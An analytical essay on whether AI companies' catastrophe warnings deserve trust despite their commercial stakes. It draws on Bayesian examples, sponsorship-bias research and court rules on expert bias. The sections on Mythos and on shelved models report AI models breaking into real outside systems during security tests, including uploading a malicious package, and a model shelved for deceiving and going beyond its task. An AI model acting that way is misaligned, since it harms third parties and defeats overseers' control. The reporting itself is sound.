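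Amodei's own federal proposal gives the critics better evidence. In the 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for outside testing of every model above a computing threshold, and for government power to block those that pose unacceptable risks in hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated AI research. The essay mentions no minimum revenue below which a company would be exempt. A developer cannot recall an open model after release, so a government might well judge it more harshly than a closed one with the same abilities. Amodei did ask for safeguards against political favoritism, but these would not help a challenger that lacked the money or staff to pass the tests.

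Sacks objected to the whole idea of approval. Kahn reports that Sacks argued a federal regulator would create long queues of models waiting for tests and handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Sacks called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize" and pointed out that Amodei's post never directly addressed Baker's story about Anthropic as the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, had called the story "complete and utter nonsense".

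Anthropic and OpenAI would have to wait in that queue too, and companies that were behind would gain time to catch up. Sacks's objection is a serious argument against licensing, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that Amodei wants licensing to profit from it. The two are consistent only if the regulator approved large companies quickly and kept small ones waiting, which can happen when an agency depends on the expertise of the firms it supervises.

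### Warnings, launches and fundraising

The timing of Anthropic's actions in 2026 looks suspicious at first. In April it announced a model that it considered too dangerous to sell openly, and in May it raised money. In June it filed confidentially to go public, published the blog post about slower development, and introduced a new flagship model. Amodei's September essay came a month before the company made its filing public.

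However, Anthropic was launching something or raising money in nearly every one of those months, so almost any warning would have come close to a launch or a funding round. A proper test would go back several years and compare the number of warnings in the weeks before funding rounds and launches with the number in quieter periods. Companies test new models just before launch and discover dangers then, so the test would also have to allow for an honest company publishing many of its warnings at launch time.

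There appears to be no published study of how investors or customers respond to AI companies' warnings. The closest work is *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, which examines American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. It finds that long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. Investors may have lowered their expectations of growth or come to think extreme outcomes less likely. The same method could be applied to warnings, but if a company issued a warning on the day it released a model, their effects would be hard to separate.

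Sales figures can't settle the matter either. According to Kahn, Anthropic's annual revenue pace rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, partly because of demand for its coding tools. Sales to customers who want a tool that writes good code are not evidence that fear attracts buyers. Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and data centers and were making business harder for the industry. Baker and Sacks could both be right if the warnings harm the industry but help Anthropic stand out within it. Amodei answered that the public's distrust came mostly from AI companies' failure to deliver the benefits they had promised.

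### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders could check the most disputed warning of 2026 because it concerned a specific product. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic's main evidence was its models' success at writing exploits, which are working attacks built on a flaw in a program. When asked to exploit already repaired flaws in the Firefox browser, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Amodei later wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic consequence.

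Sam Altman, whose company sells competing models, called this "fear-based marketing" on a podcast that month. The suspicion was reasonable, because restricting a product to selected organizations makes it seem valuable, and the organizations worried enough to want it were also potential customers. Cal Newport, who sells no rival model, shared the suspicion.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview. In one exercise, a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, although the simulated network had no defenders to notice it. AISLE, a security startup, produced evidence on the other side. It gave small, cheap open models the pieces of code that contained flaws Anthropic had publicized,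 and all eight models spotted the best-known one. But AISLE had already told the models where to look, and finding the right place is much of the work in a program with millions of lines. AISLE also sells AI security tools, so it had an interest in the result.

In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but the practical gain in discovering flaws was unclear. So Anthropic was right about exploitation, the ability it had measured best, but Amodei's "beyond doubt" went further than the evidence on discovery allowed. The lead was also limited. If the trend had continued without Mythos, other models would have reached the same level around November, so giving defenders a head start made sense, but it would not last long.

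Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on June 9, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Critics can fairly ask how a danger that justified such alarm in April became manageable in two months. The safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than Anthropic suggested. Frightening claims also hurt Anthropic, because a government that believes them may restrict the product, as the Trump administration did that same month when it temporarily limited foreign access to Fable 5.

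Events over the summer supported the claim about hacking but damaged Anthropic's reputation for care. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In one, Claude Mythos 5, a successor to the preview model, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

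Anthropic published these mistakes of its own, which a company using danger as advertising would probably have kept quiet. It may have had little choice, since the owners of the affected systems could have gone public and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had already drawn attention to such tests. The incidents still support the original warning better than any benchmark could, because the models got into systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

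### Shelved models and paused training

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, said that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to go beyond its assigned task. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help.

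OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. It paused parts of it for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face, and in August it said that some of its largest training runs were still on hold. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its competitors kept working during these pauses, which put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

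The cost to OpenAI was probably modest. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before it shelved GPT-6.1, so customers already had several new models to use. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI could presumably reuse some of the work on the abandoned model. It could also have used idle chips for other work during the pauses, such as serving customers. OpenAI has not published what any of this cost, so nobody can say whether the company gave up more than it gained in reputation.

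The decisions don't prove that OpenAI believes in catastrophe, because ordinary legal caution could explain the shelving. A carmaker can delay a new model over faulty brakes without expecting a catastrophe. After the Hugging Face attack, releasing a model that the company's own tests had shown to be deceptive would have given strong evidence to anyone who later sued. California did sue over the attack in November.

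The decision makes less sense as advertising. Skill at hacking may impress a buyer, but Gangwar's headline described an assistant that lies to its owner and opens applications without permission. The warning was about a defect, like the fires in Newport's imaginary pickup trucks.

The cancellation could still have been publicity aimed at the government. The news came out one day before the companies signed their voluntary accord at the White House, and a developer that had just withdrawn a product on its own initiative helped make the case for that arrangement. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one making it. If the timing was deliberate, OpenAI was using safety to show that binding rules were unnecessary. Sacks accuses Anthropic of using safety to obtain such rules, so the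 cancellation can't easily support his charge.

Voluntary restraint also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. Supporting a law that lets someone else impose restraint would be a better sign of sincerity. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such federal bills, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model.

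None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The version of the FRONTIER Act that House members introduced in July was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has asked for uniformity since 2024, and Anthropic also prefers a federal standard. If they supported the current bills, both companies would therefore be accepting a regulator that could stop their products without getting the single rulebook they want in exchange. Any amendments they requested would show which parts they object to most. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts appeared only in the first week of December, and federal lobbying reports for the last three months of 2026 are due on January 20.

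## How much an interest should lower trust

If the lobbying reports due in January show that Anthropic and OpenAI tried to weaken all three federal bills, people would have reason to think less of both companies, but future models would be just as dangerous as before. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. C. S. Lewis mocked one form of it in a 1941 essay with the story of an invented boy, Ezekiel Bulver. Bulver's father argues that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother answers that he only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that he never has to refute anybody, since he can assume his opponents are wrong and explain how they went astray.

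"They profit from the warning, so it is false" is an argument of Bulver's kind. Anyone can check the claim about triangles with a ruler, but listeners often can't check a claim and have to trust the speaker. If a mechanic tells a driver who knows nothing about brakes that hers are worn out, she has good reason to ask whether he earns a commission on new ones. The commission has no bearing on whether her brakes are worn, but it may make him more likely to recommend new brakes to people who don't need them.

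"They profit, so trust them less" can be a sound argument about the part of a warning that rests on trust. In the botnet forecast, Amodei's stake in Anthropic is a reason to doubt his judgment of how fast the models will improve, but not METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack.

### A worked example

How much an interest should lower trust in a warning depends on how often the speaker would give that warning if the danger were real, and how often they would give it if the danger were not. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of AI risk.

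If 100 of 1,000 alleged dangers are real, each has a 10% chance of being real before an expert speaks. A disinterested expert warns about 80% of the real dangers and 20% of the others, which makes 80 correct warnings and 180 false alarms. Since 80 of the 260 warnings are correct, a warning from this expert raises the chance to about 31%.

A second expert gains by warning, and warns in 95% of the cases where the danger is real and 75% of the cases where it isn't. Across 100 real dangers and 900 other cases, this expert gives 95 correct warnings and 675 false alarms, so a warning raises the chance of real danger only from 10% to 12%. The expert need not be lying, because someone who sincerely sees danger nearly everywhere would warn at the same rates.

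A third expert stands to lose by warning, like an engineer who risks a job by criticizing the employer's product. This expert warns about half of the real dangers and only 5% of the harmless cases, which makes 50 correct warnings and 45 false alarms. The chance that a warning is correct rises to 53%. The third expert misses far more real dangers than the other two, but this expert's warnings deserve the most belief because harmless cases so rarely trigger them.

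| Expert | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Chance the danger is real after a warning | Chance after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing to gain or lose | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Gains by warning | 95% | 75% | 12% | 2% |
| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 53% | 6% |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same results in one step. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. The rule multiplies these odds by the rate of warning when the danger is real divided by the rate when it is not. That ratio is 4 for the disinterested expert, about 1.27 for the one who gains and 10 for the one who loses. For the disinterested expert, the odds become 4 to 9, or about 31%.

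The formula also shows that an expert's interest can justify at most ignoring a warning, not treating it as evidence against the danger. If the expert would warn whatever the facts, the ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. The chance could fall below 10% only if the expert warned more often about imaginary dangers than about real ones, and a wish to frighten people doesn't give anyone a reason to do that.

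Warnings from several interested experts are stronger evidence than a warning from one if the experts reached their views independently. Five such warnings, each multiplying the odds by 1.27, raise the chance to 27%. It takes about six to match a warning from one disinterested expert. If four of the five experts merely repeat the first, the chance stays at 12%, the same as after one warning. Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Five colleagues who have read the same reports and trained under the same people might amount to two independent judgments, which would raise the chance to 15%.

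An interested expert's silence can be informative too. If the expert who gains by warning says nothing, the chance drops from 10% to 2%, slightly lower than when the disinterested expert says nothing, because the interested expert would have raised the alarm with almost any excuse. Someone who believes that Sam Altman profits from fear should find it reassuring that he left extinction out of his list of concerns for Congress in 2023, but someone who thinks that frightening legislators would have hurt OpenAI should learn little from the omission.

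The last row of the table also applies to a skeptic who would lose money under strict safety rules. If that skeptic sees no danger, the chance falls only to 6%, compared with 3% when a disinterested expert sees none. Jensen Huang's reassurance should therefore move a listener less than Arvind Narayanan's, just as Amodei's warning should move a listener less than Yoshua Bengio's.

These results depend heavily on the 75% false-alarm rate. If the second expert raised false alarms 40% of the time, a warning would bring the chance to 21% instead of 12%. Nobody has measured this rate for AI executives.

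### When rival interests bring out the truth

Legislatures and courts usually hear from people with opposing interests and hope that each side will expose what the other leaves out. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) works out mathematically when this hope is justified. In its model, speakers can be vague or leave things out, but they can't lie. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) borrows its definition of a verifiable message as a set of possibilities that must include the true one. The seller of a car that gets 35 miles to the gallon can say that it gets at least 30, or say nothing about fuel, but can't say that it gets at least 36.

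Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, also used a car sale to explain the idea in *Adversary Inferences* (1996). A seller says truthfully that a car gets at least 35 miles to the gallon. A naive buyer imagines 40. A skeptical buyer concludes that it gets exactly 35, because a seller with a 36-mile car would have said 36. The seller hasn't mentioned the bumpers, so the skeptical buyer assumes that they are as weak as the law allows.

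Economists call this process unraveling. The seller of the best car gains by proving its quality. Once buyers know this, they take silence to mean that a car is not the best, so the seller of the second-best car gains by proving its quality too. The same reasoning applies to each next-best car, until only the seller of the worst car has nothing to gain by speaking. A well-informed skeptic can therefore learn everything from one biased speaker, even if no rival is there to contradict the speaker.

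Competing speakers can help when the listener is less skeptical or less informed. If two speakers want opposite decisions, any mistake the listener is about to make will hurt one of them, and that speaker can correct it by producing the evidence. Milgrom and Roberts found that strongly opposed interests can reduce or even remove the listener's need for knowledge and shrewdness. When the speakers' interests are less opposed, good decisions may require both competing speakers and a skeptical listener.

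Later models cast doubt on this result. *Strategic behavior at trial* (Botelho, 2001) describes work by Farmer and Pecorino that made different assumptions about how a jury's prejudice affects its reading of the evidence. In their version, hearing both sides could make the jury's original bias worse.

Laboratory evidence gives some support to competition between advisers. In experiments by Boudreau and McCubbins (*Nothing But the Truth?*, 2008), participants had 60 seconds to answer each math problem from the SAT, a college admission test, and won or lost 50 cents per answer. For each problem, two randomly chosen participants saw the correct answer and advised the rest. One adviser benefited when the listeners answered correctly, and the other had interests that conflicted with theirs. The listeners didn't know which was which, so in theory they should have ignored both. Instead they did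 better than a control group that worked alone. The gain came from the problems on which both advisers told the truth, and listeners seemed to believe the advisers when the two agreed. Penalties for lying and the threat of verification often helped further, and small penalties could work as well as large ones.

A legislator could apply the rule of thumb to AI. Anthropic and some of its fiercest critics agree that automated hacking has become dangerous, so that claim deserves more belief than a forecast of AI takeover, on which they disagree. But Boudreau and McCubbins gave their advisers the right answers, whereas no company or skeptic knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so rivalry cannot make either side reveal it.

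Easterbrook lists the conditions for a listener to learn reliably from interested speakers. The listener must be able to verify statements later, and speakers must face penalties for false ones. The listener must also know which way each speaker leans, what information matters and what the speaker knows, and must be capable of deciding correctly given all the information. Easterbrook thought courts met none of these conditions, and that a second lawyer in the room was a poor substitute for an expert listener.

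AI companies' statements about tests come closer to meeting the conditions than their forecasts do. Britain's AI Security Institute could test Claude Mythos Preview independently, and the security startup AISLE, as a competitor, had reason to look for weaknesses in Anthropic's claims. But nobody can verify a forecast that a swarm of agents could seize the internet within a year until the year is over. Even if no such attack happened, that would not prove the forecast unreasonable, because an event with a 20% chance of happening fails to happen four times out of five.

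An AI developer's silence is also harder to interpret than a car seller's. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains that unraveling fails when listeners don't know how much evidence a speaker has and the speaker can't prove a lack of it. If a developer publishes nothing about whether its model could help make a biological weapon, it may have found a danger and kept quiet, found nothing worth reporting, or never run the test. If developers had to list the tests they had run, outsiders could draw better conclusions from missing results.

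Rivals in this debate can also share an interest. Amodei and Marc Andreessen want different laws, but both have stakes in AI companies that are worth more if investors expect AI to become extremely powerful, so neither has much reason to look for evidence that progress will be slow. A legislator who hears only from the two of them could get a thorough argument about regulation but very little challenge to their shared assumption that progress will be fast.

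### How large the effect is in other fields

Researchers have studied how money affects results far more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from an organization that compiles medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would.

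The sponsored studies matched the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and did better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the checks had missed the source of the bias. A company might, for example, compare its drug with too low a dose of a competitor's. Part of the gap could also arise without bias, if companies mainly fund trials of drugs that already look promising.

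The review also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83. Its comparison of harmful side effects used only four papers and had a confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93, so it can't show whether sponsors played down harms.

More recent figures show the same pattern. Among the 409 industry-funded trials covered by *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favored the sponsor in 92% of those that industry paid for entirely and 80% of those with mixed funding. But *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, which pooled animal studies of the cholesterol drugs, found larger estimated benefits in the studies without industry sponsorship. The industry-sponsored studies still reached favorable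 conclusions more often, in 18 of 19 studies compared with 21 of 28 for the others. A company deciding whether to pay for human trials may want accurate measurements from its animal studies, even if it describes the results favorably afterwards.

An effect the size of Cochrane's would change the worked example only a little. Suppose an interest made experts warn 1.27 times as often as disinterested ones, and that every extra warning was a false alarm. A warning would then raise the chance from 10% to 24%, compared with 31% for the disinterested expert. In the example, a warning from the invented expert who gains by warning raises it only to 12%, because that expert warns about three times as often as the disinterested one.

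Tobacco money had a much larger effect. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, had two assessors rate the quality of 106 review articles without knowing who had written them. After allowing for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that only an author's tie to the tobacco industry predicted a conclusion that passive smoking was harmless, with an odds ratio of 88.4. If 10% of unconnected authors found passive smoking harmless, that ratio would mean about 91% of connected authors did. The confidence interval was wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lowest figure would mean about 65%. Lisa Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

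These comparisons can't show whether money changed anyone's mind, because the tobacco companies may have chosen scientists who already agreed with them. An experiment can separate the two explanations. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Daniel Murrie and colleagues, 2013) reports one on forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for the courts. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the method. The researchers offered free training in two standard tests for judging how dangerous an offender is. In return, the trainees agreed to come back and score case files for $100 each. Three weeks later, a lawyer spent 15 minutes describing the case to each of 108 trainees, as a prosecutor to some and as a defense lawyer to the others. The trainees then all scored the same offenders.

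On the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average than those who thought they were working for the defense. In 29% of all possible pairs of a prosecution expert and a defense expert, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher. Ordinary variation should produce a gap that large in fewer than 3% of pairs. The difference between the two sides was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgment. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time.

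The researchers controlled which side the experts thought they were on, so the assignment must have caused the difference. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, Murrie noted that not every participant showed the bias and that most people in the field try to be objective. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable, participants tended to name people unlike themselves. Older experts suspected younger ones, and public employees suspected private practitioners.

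Some experts also favor one side before anybody hires them. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists in death penalty jurisdictions whether they would take capital cases for the prosecution, the defense or the court. About 9% would work only for the defense, or only for the defense and the court, and they supported the death penalty less than colleagues who would work for anyone. None would work only for the prosecution. Another 20% would not take capital cases at all, so the experts who appear in them are not representative of the profession.

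Later experiments on hired experts have given mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case. The side they were working for did not significantly affect how credible they found the child's statement, but it did affect which evidence they emphasized. The defense's experts gave more prominence to facts that undermined the statement. Half of the participants used a structured method, listing rival explanations in a table and checking each fact against all of them, but this did not significantly reduce the bias. An expert can therefore reach a fair overall judgment and still present the reasons in a slanted way.

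People can exaggerate a claim they have an interest in and still be basically right. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three tests that predict whether offenders will commit new crimes, which researchers can check against later records. The correlation between score and outcome (0 is no relationship, 1 is a perfect one) was 0.37 in studies by the tests' designers and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. If the independent figure is right, the designers overstated the strength of their tests by about a third, but the tests did predict new crimes.

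### What carries over to AI

In all of these fields, researchers could check interested experts against other evidence, such as other trials of similar drugs, other scores for the same offender or records of later crimes. Catastrophic AI risk has no outcomes to check and few comparable groups of experts. Katja Grace's survey comes closest to such a comparison, but its industry group was too broad to show how much a stake in a frontier developer changes a forecast.

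The sponsors in these studies also had a different kind of interest. Drug makers wanted to show that their products worked, and tobacco companies that theirs did no harm. None of the studies looked at a company that might gain by exaggerating its product's danger. The sponsorship research therefore applies most directly to a developer's claim that its safeguards work or that a model is safe enough to release. It also applies to reassurances from investors and chip makers, though these are usually opinions, while a drug company at least has to run a trial.

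Murrie's experiment fits warnings better because it tested influence in both directions, and some experts leaned toward seeing more danger. The gap was wider on the scoring form that left more to personal judgment, and forecasting AI takes far more judgment than either form, so an interest may well affect AI forecasts more. The experts had met their supposed employer for 15 minutes and earned a few hundred dollars, while a researcher at a frontier developer may have years of friendships there and most of a family's savings in its shares. But those researchers also chose their employer, often because they already believed that AI was dangerous, so some of what looks like the influence of money would exist without it.

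Cochrane's finding about results and conclusions is a reason to read a company's measurements before its summary of them. Anthropic's measurements of Mythos Preview held up better than Amodei's broader statement about what the model had proved.

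## How an expert's interest is raised at trial

Cochrane's reviewers could compare thousands of clinical trials to see how sponsorship affected the results, but a jury usually hears one or two experts on a subject. It learns what they stand to gain only if a lawyer finds out and asks. In federal court, lawyers get several chances to do this, starting months before the trial. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

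### Disclosure of pay and past testimony

In federal civil lawsuits, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an expert hired for a case to write and sign a report. The report must give the expert's opinions and the reasons for them, the facts and data the expert considered, and the expert's publications from the past ten years. It must also list the cases in which the expert testified during the past four years and state the expert's pay for this one. The party that hired the expert must give the other side the report at least 90 days before trial, unless the judge sets another date. A party that leaves something out may lose the right to use the expert.

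The list of cases shows whether an expert always testifies for the same kind of client. The statement of pay is less useful in a dispute about AI, because it covers only the lawsuit. A professor who earns $20,000 from a case and owns $2 million of shares in a frontier developer has to report only the $20,000. Most experts who weren't hired for the case don't have to write a report, so the people with the largest stakes may disclose the least at this stage. If an Anthropic engineer testifies about tests she ran as part of her job, the lawyer who calls her usually has to disclose only a summary of her opinions and the facts behind them.

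Lawyers can ask an expert about shares and grants at a deposition, which is sworn questioning before trial. Rule 26 keeps most correspondence between lawyers and their hired experts private, but not the parts about pay. Courts differ on how far a lawyer may investigate an expert's personal finances. In *Elkins v. Syken* (1996), the Florida Supreme Court let lawyers ask roughly how much of an expert's work was for plaintiffs and how much for defendants. It let them demand tax and business records only in the most unusual circumstances, partly because intrusive demands would discourage people from serving as experts.

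### Subpoenas for funding records

An expert's institute and its donors often hold the records of who funds the institute, but they are not part of the lawsuit. Under Rule 45, a lawyer can demand the records by signing a subpoena, an order to hand over documents or testify, without asking the judge first. The records must be relevant to a claim or defense, and the effort of producing them must be in proportion to their value in the case. A recipient who thinks the demand goes too far can ask a judge to cancel or narrow it.

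OpenAI sent such subpoenas in 2025 to organizations that had criticized it. Elon Musk, a co-founder who provided much of OpenAI's early funding, had sued the company, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable purpose. OpenAI replied that Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, was attacking a competitor. It then tried to find out whether he or other competitors were behind some of its critics. According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, which they called overly broad and a form of intimidation.

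One was Encode, an AI safety group that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring and worked on SB 53, the California transparency bill. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reports that OpenAI served two subpoenas in early August, one to Encode and one to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Calvin's account of a sheriff's deputy knocking as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin said that OpenAI wanted all his private communications about SB 53, and that he kept quiet until Governor Newsom had signed the bill because he didn't want to distract from it. He also wrote that Encode had no communications with Musk to hand over.

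Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, had a similar visit on August 19. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the Midas Project published a 50-page report on OpenAI's evolution. OpenAI demanded, among other things, all of the group's communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

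Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave a different account. He said Encode had sided with Musk early in the case, so OpenAI wanted to know about conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that sheriff's deputies routinely deliver subpoenas and that OpenAI was not suing Encode or Calvin. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on harmonizing it with other standards. Some of his colleagues were uneasy, including Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

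Kwon's explanation fits some of the demands better than others. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop the restructuring, and it is fair to ask whether Musk paid for it. Federal appeals courts require most outside groups to state who paid for a brief. The suspicion wasn't far-fetched, because Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. But Calvin's messages about a transparency bill would reveal little about whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. They could matter if Musk had directed the lobbying, but a request limited to communications with Musk would have uncovered that.

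Political groups also have some legal protection. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that the First Amendment can shield a campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit, because people organize less freely if they expect to hand such messages over. The opponents must show an unusually strong need for them. A group that receives a demand for its messages still needs a lawyer to make the First Amendment argument, which is a serious expense for an organization with one employee. Judges can also stop a party from investigating a rival's motives too early. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on August 29 a magistrate judge made OpenAI wait before seeking more evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy its assets and any part Meta had played in it.

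### The motion to exclude

Once the experts have written reports and sat for depositions, a party can ask the judge to exclude some or all of their testimony. Lawyers often call this a Daubert motion, after the 1993 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to check whether scientific testimony is reliable. Under Rule 702, the judge examines the expert's qualifications and reasoning. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude even relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value. Neither rule mentions an expert's interests, and in cases from other fields judges have mostly left those to the jury.

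In *Musk v. Altman*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California applied both rules to a prominent witness on catastrophic AI risk. Musk had hired Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has studied AI for nearly fifty years, and OpenAI asked her to exclude his testimony. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), issued on March 25, she ruled that he was qualified and then reviewed his four opinions. One concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most tasks.

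| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful and transformative technology | Not relevant to the case | Admitted |
| AI poses substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider social effects unless people learn more about how to control it | Not relevant to the case | Admitted |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue AGI in spite of the risks | Rests on Russell's word and an anonymous news article | Admitted |
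| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately | Speculative and unreliable | Excluded |

The fourth opinion failed because of the probabilities Russell cited for AI causing human extinction. OpenAI objected that they were "unsourced hearsay" that he had not analyzed himself. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered as proof that the statement is true. At a hearing on March 13, Musk's side confirmed that Russell did not adopt the probabilities as his own opinion. Gonzalez Rogers answered that an expert may not be a mere "conduit" for other people's statements. She added that, so far as the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value. Local News Matters reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the hearing that Russell himself put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, but the ruling rests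 on Musk's confirmation that the cited probabilities were not Russell's.

Her reasoning about Russell did not address bias. She even cited his role in founding the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI as part of the experience that supported his third opinion. A critic of the safety movement would call that role an interest.

The same order admitted an estimate by Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, that sounds at least as speculative. Wazzan calculated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value, based on Musk's share of the early funding, the stake the founders had proposed for him in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his nonmonetary contributions. The defendants objected that Wazzan had picked convenient factors, but Gonzalez Rogers held that this went to the weight of his testimony rather than its admissibility. Unlike Russell, who had repeated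 other people's numbers without explaining how they had reached them, Wazzan had calculated his own and explained each step.

An expert who wants to give a court a probability of catastrophe should derive it or defend the method behind it. Rule 703 allows experts to rely on outside data if others in their field reasonably would, so an expert may be able to rely on a survey such as Katja Grace's. But the expert would have to defend the survey's reliability, which Grace herself doubts.

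In a separate ruling on Musk's motives, the judge mostly refused his request to exclude evidence about xAI, its chatbot Grok, and his February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets. She wrote that "Musk's credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue." At the March hearing she had pointed out that he was seeking billions of dollars that he could use to compete with OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's motives fair game in upcoming OpenAI trial, judge says* (2026). But she ruled out a "mini-trial" on xAI's corporate charter. She also barred questions about the family litigation of Microsoft's expert, Jonathan Arnold, which had nothing to do with his opinions.

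### Cross-examination for bias

The Federal Rules of Evidence contain no general rule on bias. The Supreme Court explained how lawyers may prove it in *United States v. Abel* (1984), a bank robbery case. Kurt Ehle, who had pleaded guilty, was going to testify that John Abel took part. Abel's witness, Robert Mills, said Ehle had told him in prison about a plan to accuse Abel falsely. The prosecutor then had Ehle testify that all three men belonged to a secret prison gang whose members had to lie for one another.

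The justices unanimously upheld the use of this evidence. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that bias is a relationship that might lead a witness to "slant, unconsciously or otherwise, his testimony", and that proof of it is almost always relevant. This definition covers sincere witnesses, so a lawyer can ask a safety researcher about funding without accusing them of lying. If the witness denies being biased, the lawyer can also prove it through other witnesses and documents.

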